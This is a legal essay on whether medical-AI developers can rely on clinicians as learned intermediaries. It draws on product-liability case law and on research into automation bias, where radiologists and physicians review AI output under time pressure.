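### Warning the hospital as well as the doctor

In the invented case, a warning may have to reach the hospital to be effective, because the hospital controls the radiologist's time. The Washington Supreme Court required Intuitive Surgical to warn a hospital directly about its da Vinci robot.

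In September 2008, Dr Scott Bildsten used the robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate at Harrison Medical Center. Bildsten had done the operation many times without the robot, but only twice with it, both times under supervision. Experts later testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 robotic procedures to become confident. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and three previous lower abdominal operations, either of which made him unsuitable under the manufacturer's advice. Because of Taylor's weight, Bildsten also did not follow the company's instruction to tilt him steeply head-down. The operation tore Taylor's rectum. He needed a ventilator, became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided, and he died about four years later.

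Taylor's family settled with the hospital and the doctors and went to trial against Intuitive. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. The Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital. The vote was six to three, according to the Associated Press (2017).

A Washington statute requires manufacturers to provide warnings "with the product", and Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, concluded that this includes warning the buyer. The learned intermediary rule did not excuse the company from warning the hospital, because a doctor's role is to pass warnings on to patients, not to the hospital. Hospitals have their own duty to patients, and they need to know the robot's risks to decide well which surgeons may use it. Owens compared the hospital to an airline,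 which needs the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do.

The same reasoning would apply to the scan-reading AI. If the developer tells only the radiologist that someone must read every cleared scan in full, the warning reaches a person who has ten seconds per scan, but not the hospital, which could change that limit. A software developer could also easily make the opposite mistake, sending its documentation to the department that bought the system without reaching the clinicians who use it.

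Developers outside Washington may not have to worry much about *Taylor*. *Expanding Duties, Eroding Protections*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the decision an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow. The firm writes for companies that would benefit if that were true, but the ruling does depend on a Washington statute. The court also allowed the jury at the new trial to consider whether Bildsten's own negligence had cut off Intuitive's liability, so a manufacturer that fails to warn the hospital can still avoid liability if the doctor was careless enough.

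### The unread warning

A patient who proves that the warning was inadequate can still lose on causation. Under the usual test, the patient must show that an adequate warning would have changed what the doctor did, which is hard if the doctor does not read warnings.

In November 1998, Dr Gerald Trostler diagnosed Victor Motus with moderate depression and gave him samples of the antidepressant Zoloft. Motus died by suicide six days later. His widow, Flora, sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, for not warning that the drug could cause suicide. Trostler testified that he had not read the package insert until after the death and had not relied on anything Pfizer's representatives told him.

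In *Order Granting Summary Judgment to Defendant*, the trial judge, Matz, ruled for Pfizer even though the company did not dispute, for the purposes of its motion, that its warning was inadequate. Trostler, the prescribing doctor, had said that he would pass on information about a raised risk of suicide if told of it. But Flora Motus's lawyer never asked him whether a warning in the insert would have stopped him prescribing the drug, and admitted at the hearing to being afraid of the answer. On appeal, Tallman (2004) agreed in *Motus v. Pfizer Inc* that the adequacy of Pfizer's warnings was "irrelevant" because the doctor had not read them.

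Courts in some states make this easier for patients by presuming that the doctor would have read and followed an adequate warning, so the manufacturer has to produce evidence that this doctor would not have. Matz cited decisions applying the presumption in Ohio and Massachusetts, but found that no California court had adopted it. The presumption should help most when the doctor has died or cannot remember. If the doctor plainly admits to never reading the insert, that may be enough to rebut the presumption, although one Ohio decision let the jury decide whether to believe a doctor who said a warning would have made no difference.

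Patients can also argue that the manufacturer's marketing led the doctor to disregard a warning. California's highest court accepted in 1973 that a vigorous sales campaign can nullify an otherwise adequate warning. This argument could matter for an AI developer whose manual requires a full reading of every cleared scan while its sales staff promise hospitals that radiologists will spend less time on those scans. But Matz doubted the argument could have helped Flora Motus, because Trostler had not relied on anything Pfizer said.

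### Himes and the patient who would have refused

*Himes v. Somatics* gave California patients another way to prove causation. Dr Raymond Fidaleo used a machine made by Somatics to give Michelle Himes electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression, after at least nine medicines had failed to relieve it. Himes says she was warned only about short-term memory loss, and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia. A federal trial judge ruled for Somatics because Fidaleo would have recommended the treatment even if the company had given a stronger warning.

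The appeals court agreed about Fidaleo but thought he might have passed a stronger warning on to Himes. It asked the California Supreme Court whether that could be enough to prove causation, and in June 2024 the court unanimously held that it could. A patient can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it.

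Groban reasoned that because informed consent law leaves the final decision to the patient, it would be odd to ignore that decision when a manufacturer has kept a risk from the doctor. Himes could not succeed by testifying alone that she would have refused the treatment, because anyone who has been injured is likely to say that afterwards. A court must consider how a prudent patient would have weighed the severity of the illness, the alternatives already tried and the likely benefit. Groban accepted that such a patient would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that the doctor believed necessary to save their life.

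Boranian (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, complains that the new test piles "hypothetical upon hypothetical". The new test does add steps, but the older one also requires guessing what a doctor would have done with a warning that did not exist. Other states may not follow California. The Ninth Circuit (2014), applying Washington law in an unpublished decision, required evidence that the physician, not the patient, would have acted differently.

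The new test may not help a patient whose doctor reads nothing, since a doctor cannot pass on a warning without seeing it. Somatics argued that the claim should fail because Fidaleo had never read the materials it sent him. Groban did not decide that point or the effect of a doctor's negligence in reading or communicating a warning. Three months later, a federal judge in California ruled for an implant manufacturer in *Canty v. DePuy Orthopaedics*. Boranian (2024) reports that the surgeon, a former consultant to the company, could not recall relying on any statement or document from it. The judge held that a stronger warning could not have affected the choice of implant or what the surgeon told the patient.

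A developer that hides a weakness may therefore escape the warning claim if the reviewer ignores its notices, even though it might have had to pay if the reviewer read every one. The injured patient can still sue the careless reviewer for malpractice.

An AI developer may find the unread-warning defence harder to use than a drug company does, because the developer controls the screen the clinician works on. In *Motus*, the warning would have been in a leaflet that the doctor never opened. A patient harmed by an AI could argue that an adequate warning would have appeared beside the result, where the radiologist had to see it before signing. The product cards in *Sterling* support this argument. But radiologists would soon start clicking past a notice that appeared on all 19,620 cleared scans. A notice on only the 510 scans closest to the threshold would be much harder to dismiss as useless.

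### Both tests applied to the missed bleed

Suppose the patient's bleed was thin, and the developer knew that the AI missed 16% of thin bleeds but disclosed only the overall miss rate of 5%. Under the usual test, the patient needs evidence that the radiologist would have acted differently if told about the 16% rate. The radiologist could testify, for instance, that they would have looked along the skull first. Under Matz, a patient can prove causation by showing that a warned doctor would have detected a problem earlier, so the patient need not show that the radiologist would have stopped using the AI.

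The radiologist has a reason to give that testimony, because it shifts some blame to the developer. Admitting to never having opened the manual would help the developer and make the radiologist look careless. Matz found Trostler's similar admission more believable because it went against the doctor's professional interest.

The patient must also show that looking along the skull would probably have revealed this bleed, which in civil cases generally means a chance of more than 50%. If a warned radiologist with ten seconds would have caught 12 of the 16 thin bleeds the AI missed, the patient has a good case. If the radiologist would have caught only six, the chance is under 38%, and the claim fails on those figures alone. Six patients a year would then have missed a timely diagnosis because there was no warning, yet none could prove it from the statistics. An individual claim could still succeed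 if an expert could point to the bleed on the scan and explain that anyone looking there would have seen it.

If ten seconds was too short for any warning to help, the patient would have to argue that the developer should have warned the hospital, and that the hospital would then have allowed more time. *Taylor* supports this argument in Washington. For the same reason as the radiologist, a hospital manager might well say that the hospital would have allowed more time.

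The patient-refusal test from *Himes* fits this case badly. Himes knew that she was having electroconvulsive therapy and could have refused it. The patient with the missed bleed probably did not know that an AI had read the scan, and refusing the scan itself would have made no sense. Most prudent patients who knew about the ten-second limit would surely have had the scan but insisted on a full human reading. The patient would therefore have little trouble showing that a warning would have changed a prudent patient's choice, which is the hardest part of the test for someone like Himes. The difficulty is proving that the radiologist would have passed the warning on, since the radiologist and the patient never spoke.

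A hospital could create that conversation by telling patients about its AI. *Consent All the Way Down* describes a framework by Mello, Char and Xu under which hospitals would ask for patients' consent to some AI tools, notify them about others and do neither for the rest. The choice would depend on the risk of harm and how much the patient could do with the information. If the hospital had a notification policy, the patient could argue that a proper warning from the developer would have appeared in the notice. But a patient who arrives with a possible brain bleed may be unable to read it.

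## How to tell real human review from nominal review

A warning to a clinician protects the developer because the clinician is supposed to act on it. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to catch errors. Section 6(d)(2) of the Restatement covers such situations by requiring a manufacturer to warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that clinicians will be unable to reduce the risk by following its warnings.

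In their official comment, the drafters explain that this can happen when a clinician has a "much-diminished role" in evaluating the product or deciding to use it, as in mass vaccination. They add that the manufacturer has to warn patients only if a direct warning is feasible and can be effective. FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine*, an overview sympathetic to manufacturers, interprets the comment as simply writing the earlier vaccine cases into the Restatement. But the section's wording is not limited to vaccines, and some courts have found the doctor's role too small in other situations.

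### Vaccines given without a doctor's judgment

In March 1963, Glynn Davis, a 39-year-old man, took an oral polio vaccine at a clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Within a month Davis had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. The manufacturer, Wyeth, had told the medical society organising the campaign about a Surgeon General's report linking this type of vaccine to polio in adults, and had packed a leaflet with every bottle of 100 doses. The pharmacist did not read the leaflet, and the campaign's posters did not mention any risk.

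In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (Merrill, 1968), the vaccine's risk of causing polio was less than one case per million doses. The Surgeon General also expected fewer than one adult in a million to catch polio naturally that year, so Davis was about as likely to get polio from the vaccine as without it. The Ninth Circuit concluded that Davis had a real choice to make and needed to know the risk. A doctor would normally help a patient weigh such a choice, but the clinic gave the vaccine "to all comers", so Wyeth had to warn the recipients itself or oblige the medical society to do so. The court ordered a new trial. Judge Hamlin dissented, pointing out that Wyeth had informed the society, which then decided to go ahead.

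Wyeth was deeply involved in that campaign. One of its salesmen had managed the campaign for the society, so the company knew that nobody was warning the public. Wyeth had a smaller role in the next case. In May 1970, a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave Wyeth's vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes. About two weeks later, Anita developed polio and was paralysed from the waist down. No doctor was present at the vaccination. The nurse had read Wyeth's leaflet, but the clinic's nurses did not pass its warnings on to parents. A jury awarded $200,000.

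Wisdom (1974), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, held Wyeth liable. The company argued that it had merely sold the vaccine to the state and had not known how the clinic would give it. Wisdom accepted that genuine ignorance might have been a defence, but found that Wyeth had reason to know. Its own expert had testified that everyone in the industry knew most people received the vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics. Those clinics worked in "assembly line" fashion, often with "neither time nor personnel" for an individual medical judgment.

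The rationale that a doctor matches the product to the patient did not hold in either case. *Reyes* shows that reading the warning is not enough. The nurse knew the risk, but her job did not include deciding whether this particular child should take the vaccine.

### Contraceptives and the passive prescriber

In 1973, when Carole MacDonald was 26, her gynaecologist prescribed her contraceptive pills made by Ortho. Almost three years later she had a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. The pill dispenser carried a warning about abnormal blood clotting that could be fatal, and a booklet mentioned damage to the brain, but neither included the word "stroke". The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned the gynaecologist but not MacDonald. The trial judge still ruled for Ortho, ruling that warning the gynaecologist was enough.

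Massachusetts's highest court reinstated the verdict. Abrams (1985), in *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, reasoned that a healthy woman usually chooses the pill herself, which leaves the doctor in a "relatively passive role". She sees the doctor about once a year and has few chances to ask questions. The manufacturer could also reach her easily, since federal rules already required written information for users. Because the doctor did not really control the choice and was not well placed to explain the risks, two of the usual rationales failed. MacDonald received $800,000 and her husband $50,000, according to Pink Sheet's *Ortho-Novum Product Liability Suit*.

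Most courts have refused to make this exception for the pill, according to FindLaw. In 1989, however, a federal appeals court extended similar reasoning to an intrauterine device. That decision is relevant to AI because the court did so even though a clinician has to insert the device. The court thought that doctors generally did not make an individual medical decision about whether the device suited the patient.

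### Advertising to patients

In New Jersey, women who had used Norplant, a contraceptive implanted in the arm, alleged that Wyeth had advertised it on television and in women's magazines without mentioning that removal could cause pain and scarring. Two lower courts ruled against them, reasoning that Wyeth's duty was to warn their doctors. The state's Supreme Court sent the cases back by five votes to two, holding in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (O'Hern, 1999) that a manufacturer that markets a drug directly to patients can also have a duty to warn them.

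The idea that manufacturers cannot reach patients was the main rationale to fail here, since drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998. O'Hern also doubted that doctors still had time to explain risks. In a 1997 federal survey of 1,000 patients, only a third said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects. But O'Hern gave manufacturers considerable protection. If their advertising complies with federal rules, courts presume the warning was adequate, and patients will rarely overcome that presumption unless the company hid something.

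In *Perez*, O'Hern imagined a doctor in a position similar to that of a hurried human reviewer of AI output. A diabetic patient asks for an advertised drug, and the overburdened doctor never checks for diabetes. O'Hern thought neither the doctor nor the manufacturer should escape responsibility entirely, and a jury should divide the fault between them. But the example depends on the advertising, and O'Hern did not suggest that a doctor's workload alone would create a duty to warn the patient.

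In *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court declined to apply an advertising exception. Patricia Hamilton and her doctor had chosen the drug Remicade for her Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. She was already receiving her first infusion at another doctor's clinic when a nurse showed her the manufacturer's video. She later said that the drug had given her a lupus-like illness and that the video had left out this risk. She and her husband won about $4.6 million at trial. The court reversed the award, partly because the video could not have influenced a decision she had already made. It left open whether intentionally misleading advertising would be different, but noted that at least five jurisdictions had rejected an advertising exception.

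The usual rationale still held in *Centocor* because a doctor had compared Remicade with steroids for this patient. Green contrasted this with an earlier Texas case about a bottle cap that flew off and hit a man in the eye, in which the court held that the "mere presence of an intermediary" does not excuse a manufacturer. To rely on an intermediary, the manufacturer had to prove that the intermediary was trained, warned, familiar with the product and able to pass the warning on. Companies selling drugs through a doctor-patient relationship do not have to prove this. An AI developer in Texas would want the drug rule, while the patient would argue that a radiologist who never meets patients is more like the bottler.

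### West Virginia's rejection and return

West Virginia's highest court went further than any of these exceptions and declined to adopt the learned intermediary rule at all. In *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, the manufacturer of the drug Propulsid invoked the rule after Nancy Gellner died suddenly in 1999, on her third day of taking it. Writing for the court, Davis (2007) called the rule's justifications "largely outdated and unpersuasive". Davis relied mostly on the growth of advertising to patients, from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001, and the pressure it put on doctors. The court concluded that a rule needing so many exceptions was not worth adopting.

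Maynard (2007), concurring in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, objected that the learned intermediary doctrine would unfairly keep a small-town doctor in the lawsuit while the maker of a heavily advertised drug dropped out. A radiologist who had no say in choosing the AI could make the same complaint. A dissenting opinion at the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals favored adopting the doctrine with the Restatement's exceptions.

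West Virginia's 2016 statute overturning *Karl* includes the Restatement's duty to warn clinicians but not its duty to warn patients. Mondaq's *New and Noteworthy* therefore says the state adopted the doctrine "without any exceptions". That may be too strong, because in the Legislature's *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, lawmakers said they meant to "allow the development" of the doctrine, which gives judges some room to shape it. The statute also keeps the phrase about providers "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". A patient could argue that a radiologist with ten seconds per scan is not such a provider.

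### Six questions about the reviewer

None of these courts set out a test for nominal review, but their reasons suggest six questions a lawyer or hospital could ask about any clinician who checks an AI's output.

| Question | Where it comes from | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer judge each patient's case? | Nobody did this in the vaccine clinics described by Merrill and Wisdom | Written procedures; whether reviewers open each case or sign in batches |
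| Is there enough time per case? | The "assembly line" in *Reyes*; the overburdened doctor in *Perez* | Time logs, staffing and daily targets |
| Can the reviewer see the underlying data? | Wisdom's view that medical judgment rests on knowledge of the patient as well as the drug | Whether the screen shows the scan and history or only the AI's result |
| Is the reviewer competent to find the error? | The training requirement in the Texas bottle-cap case | Qualifications and training on this system |
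| Can the reviewer overrule the AI? | The passive prescriber in *MacDonald* | Steps needed to change a result; consequences of slowing down |
| What did the developer know about all this? | The "reason to know" test in *Reyes* and section 6(d)(2) | Contracts, sales material, support visits and usage data |

The first five questions test whether the review is real. A serious failure on one of them can be enough to make it nominal. For example, a specialist with full access to the scan and full authority to overrule the AI cannot use either without time to look. The sixth question helps decide whether the developer owes the patient a warning, or whether only the hospital and the reviewer are responsible for the failure.

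A reviewer who very rarely overrules the AI may still be reviewing its work properly. In the invented case, even a perfect radiologist would overrule the AI on only about one cleared scan in a thousand. The share of the AI's known errors that reviewers catch is more informative, and researchers have measured this in experiments.

### Whether the vaccine cases extend to AI

The argument for extending them is that a manufacturer may rely on a doctor because the doctor makes an individual judgment, and a signature without that judgment protects the patient no more than the nurse in *Reyes* did. The Restatement's test also depends on what clinicians are in a position to do, not on whether one was present. The risk is much larger too, since Davis faced a danger of less than one in a million, while a patient whose scan the AI clears has about a one in a thousand chance of having a missed bleed.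 There is also an alternative, because a radiologist could read the scan in full.

Developers may also know more than Wyeth did. Wisdom had to infer the company's knowledge from common knowledge in the industry. AI software may record when a radiologist opens and signs each scan. If the developer receives those records, it can hardly deny knowing that the review takes ten seconds.

The developer also has good arguments. Courts read the exceptions narrowly, as the response to *MacDonald* and *Perez* shows, and a judge could easily limit the vaccine cases to places where no doctor takes part. In the invented case, a qualified specialist signs every cleared scan, and a court might presume that the specialist used independent judgment, as the Washington Supreme Court did in *Dearinger*.

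The developer would add that it did not cause the hospital's poor staffing. It does not employ the radiologist or set the rota, and it may supply hundreds of hospitals that all work differently. A rule holding it responsible for each hospital's staffing would require it to police its customers. Hamlin, dissenting in *Davis*, makes a similar point about the medical society, which knew the risk and chose to proceed.

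That defence is persuasive when the developer did not know about the staffing and had no reason to know. It is much weaker when the developer did know, because Merrill held that a manufacturer cannot leave the patient's choice to the organisation that buys the product. The duty also requires only a warning, which the developer can give itself or oblige the hospital to give, and does not require the developer to fix the staffing. A court that takes the "reason to know" test seriously could therefore extend the vaccine cases without making developers responsible for every understaffed hospital. It is uncertain whether courts will do so, and a patient's lawyer should not rely on this argument alone.

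### What changes if the developer must warn the patient

Once the duty to warn is owed to the patient, even a perfect warning to the radiologist no longer defeats the claim. Ortho lost even though the jury found that it had warned MacDonald's gynaecologist adequately. The warning must also make sense to an ordinary person. Abrams required written notice of how serious and how likely the side effects were, and advice to ask a doctor for more detail. Abrams also let the jury decide that "abnormal blood clotting" did not adequately convey the risk of a stroke. A miss rate for thin bleeds would help a radiologist but might mean little to a patient. It would be clearer to tell the patient that an AI has cleared the scan, that a radiologist will look at it for only a few seconds, and that they can ask for a full reading.

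Causation also then depends on what the patient would have done, so a radiologist's failure to read the developer's notices matters much less. In *Reyes*, the court presumed that a consumer would have read and followed a proper warning, much as some states presume that doctors would. Under the same presumption, the patient with the missed bleed would not have to prove that they would have asked for a full reading. Other states may not apply this presumption.

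A signed form would not necessarily protect the developer. Anita Reyes's mother had signed one releasing the state from liability, but it contained no warning, and Wisdom held that people cannot accept a risk they do not know about. A hospital consent form that mentions "computer-assisted analysis" could fail for the same reason. A contract requiring the hospital to give patients clear notice would be better, and is one of the methods Merrill suggested.

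Some patients, such as those who arrive unconscious, cannot act on a warning. The Restatement requires a direct warning only when it is feasible and can be effective, so the developer may not have to warn the most vulnerable patients directly. Their lawyers would then have to rely on the design claim or argue that the developer should have warned the hospital.

### Sign-off at speed in insurance cases

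Very fast human sign-off has already come up in lawsuits against health insurers. These cases concern whether an insurer wrongly refused to pay for care, not whether a manufacturer warned about a product, so they do not decide anything about the learned intermediary rule. But they show how judges may react when a company promises that a human will make a decision and a computer appears to have made it.

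In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, members of Cigna's health plans allege that software picked out claims for rejection and that company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. They cite ProPublica's reporting that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says the software is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let others continue, reasoning that the plan's terms called for a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary.

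*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment. The company says the program is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota held that Medicare law blocked most of the claims. The contract claims survived because the plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

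Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true, and both depended on what the insurers had promised their members. A patient harmed by a missed bleed usually has no such written promise. But if a hospital or developer advertises that a radiologist reviews every scan, a court could likewise compare that promise with the ten-second review.

California has since regulated this kind of review through SB 1120, in force since January 2025, which bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law sets no minimum time per case, and it applies to insurers' coverage decisions, not to a radiologist reading scans. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* criticises rules that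 require a human without specifying what the human is there to do, since a physician may only be lending "institutional legitimacy" to an automated process.

### The ten-second radiologist

The radiologist in the invented case does well on two of the six questions, because radiologists are trained to find bleeds and the scan itself is on the screen.

The review is obviously too short. The radiologist signs a day's cleared scans in about nine minutes, when reading them properly would take about four and a half hours. At ten seconds per scan, a head scan with 30 images would get a third of a second per image. The radiologist might still notice a large bleed, so the review has some value, but it is hard to call it an individual judgment about whether the AI was right.

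The radiologist can presumably overrule the AI by refusing to sign a scan and setting it aside for a full reading. This power is real if the hospital allows it freely, but mostly theoretical if the hospital disciplines radiologists who fall behind. The hospital would have to disclose which is the case. Even when freely allowed, the power helps only if the radiologist notices something within ten seconds, so on these facts the review is probably nominal, at least for small bleeds.

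How much section 6(d)(2) helps the patient then depends on what the developer knew or had reason to know. Suppose the developer's manual requires a full reading of every cleared scan, and the hospital introduced the ten-second limit without telling anyone. The developer could argue strongly that it had no reason to know about the limit, and the learned intermediary rule could still protect it. The patient would have to focus on the hospital, the radiologist and the design of the AI.

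If the developer receives usage data, after one month it would have records of about 1,600 sign-offs averaging ten seconds, and *Reyes* would become a much closer precedent. The patient's position would be even stronger if a sales presentation had promised the hospital that signing cleared scans would take only nine minutes a day, because the developer would then have sold the AI on the basis of the nominal review it now relies on as a defence.

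## How many AI errors human reviewers catch

The learned intermediary rule makes sense for medical AI only if the doctors checking its output notice errors. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization also rely on doctors' checks, recommending that clinicians review and approve AI outputs (BMJ Future Health, 2026). But a brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that the assumption of effective human review "does not always hold true".

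The main threat to human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Researchers measure this by showing doctors AI output that contains known errors and counting how often the doctors accept them.

### When a language model gives doctors wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

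*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered AI suggestions put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for physicians given suggestions with planted errors in half the cases. The 76.1% figure understates the effect of the errors because it includes three cases with sound suggestions. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it was right on only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The physicians also had more than twelve minutes per case, which is more time than most reviewers get.

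In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians answered before seeing an AI system's answer and its sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

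The physicians did much worse when the AI was wrong, which happened about 92 times in 736, judging by the counts. In 48 of those cases the physician started with the right answer, and kept it in 31. In the other 44 the physician also started with a wrong answer, and none ended with the right one. Overall, the physicians finished with the right answer on about a third of the questions the AI got wrong.

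Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the more plausible wrong answers may have come with better-looking sources. Even so, the result is worrying for a doctor in the apixaban example, where the wrong dose came with guideline text that seemed to justify it.

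### When the AI misreads a scan

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment on scans, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%.

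A newer study, *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), tested a real product. Thirteen US physicians read 750 images twice, with and without the AI, at least 28 days apart. When the AI missed an abnormality, the physicians corrected it only 30% of the time. Yet they found 88.5% of all abnormalities with the AI, compared with 54.2% without it, and took 23 seconds per image instead of 40. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI. The 54.2% figure may also be low partly because the test used still images and included physicians who did not mainly read fetal scans.

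The AI was right often enough that its correct findings helped the physicians far more than its errors hurt them. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would care most about that overall gain. The 30% is more relevant in a lawsuit over a missed abnormality, because such a case arises only if the AI was wrong.

Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76, mostly about fractures the AI had missed. The count leaves out AI errors that the radiologists accepted, so it does not show what share of errors they caught. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from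 a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

The study closest to the invented case is *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), which covered 3,902 examinations for brain bleeds in an emergency radiology department. The researchers confirmed 176 bleeds. The first radiologist had missed at least 24 of them, finding at most 86%. A second radiologist found 16 of those 24. The radiologists may have missed more bleeds than these figures show, because the study would have counted a scan as normal if both radiologists and all three AI systems missed the bleed. The study suggests how many bleeds an ordinary reading can miss, but it did not test how well radiologists check an AI's work.

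### What separates the good results from the bad

Experience helps reviewers resist an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The AI's false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Experience may protect less well against misses, because a reader has to search the whole scan to find a bleed the AI missed, whereas a false alarm shows the reader where to look.

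How easily the reviewer can check the answer also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably help. In the ultrasound study, most of the misses that physicians corrected involved the stomach or the heart's ventricles.

There is less evidence on time pressure than one would expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-supported estimates of the proportion of tumour cells in a sample. In 38 of them, about 7%, the expert replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is a poor measure of how many of the AI's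 errors the experts caught.

Asking the doctor to decide first is a popular remedy, and it gives them an opinion to compare with the AI's. Chanda and colleagues found that this is not enough when the wrong answer looks well supported. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors working with the AI outperformed the AI alone. Two earlier trials with GPT-4 had similar results. In the dermatology study, the AI alone would have scored about 87%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians using it.

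Better information about the AI can improve human review. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, describes research by Lakkaraju and Farronato in which physicians who received plenty of accurate information about the AI's recommendations did better than the AI alone. Physicians who received only a little information did worse than the AI, as did those who received plenty of information that was only somewhat accurate. This supports requiring developers to give detailed, accurate warnings.

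The form of the warning matters too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained to use AI suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light serves much the same purpose as marking the 510 scans closest to the AI's threshold, so a patient could cite the trial as evidence that such marks would have helped.

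### Whether routine AI use erodes skill

A reviewer who relies on AI for years might become worse at finding what it misses. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies. After the doctors had begun using AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result.

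A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the AI, but had no significant lasting gain or loss. The trial is better designed for this question because it followed the same doctors through planned phases, though it was too small to rule out a modest decline.

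Neither study involved radiologists. The radiologist in the invented case still reads the flagged scans in full, but most of those contain bleeds the AI has already found, so reading them offers little practice at finding the ones it misses.

### The case against relying on clinicians

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the law professor W. Nicholson Price concludes from this kind of research that doctors are "poorly prepared" for their share of overseeing AI, which he calls a "hefty burden." He explained in an interview with Michigan Law that clinicians lack the time to double-check AI, tend to defer to a machine that usually does well, and in many cases trained before medical schools taught anything about AI.

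Price adds that the expert is often not there. AI could bring specialist care to places without specialists, but a tool is of little use there if an ophthalmologist must check every answer. For now, he wants hospitals to define exactly what the reviewer should do and to monitor how well the reviewer and the AI perform together. In the longer term, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators to test AI systems on the assumption that clinicians will provide little oversight, and he wants experts to audit random samples of the output.

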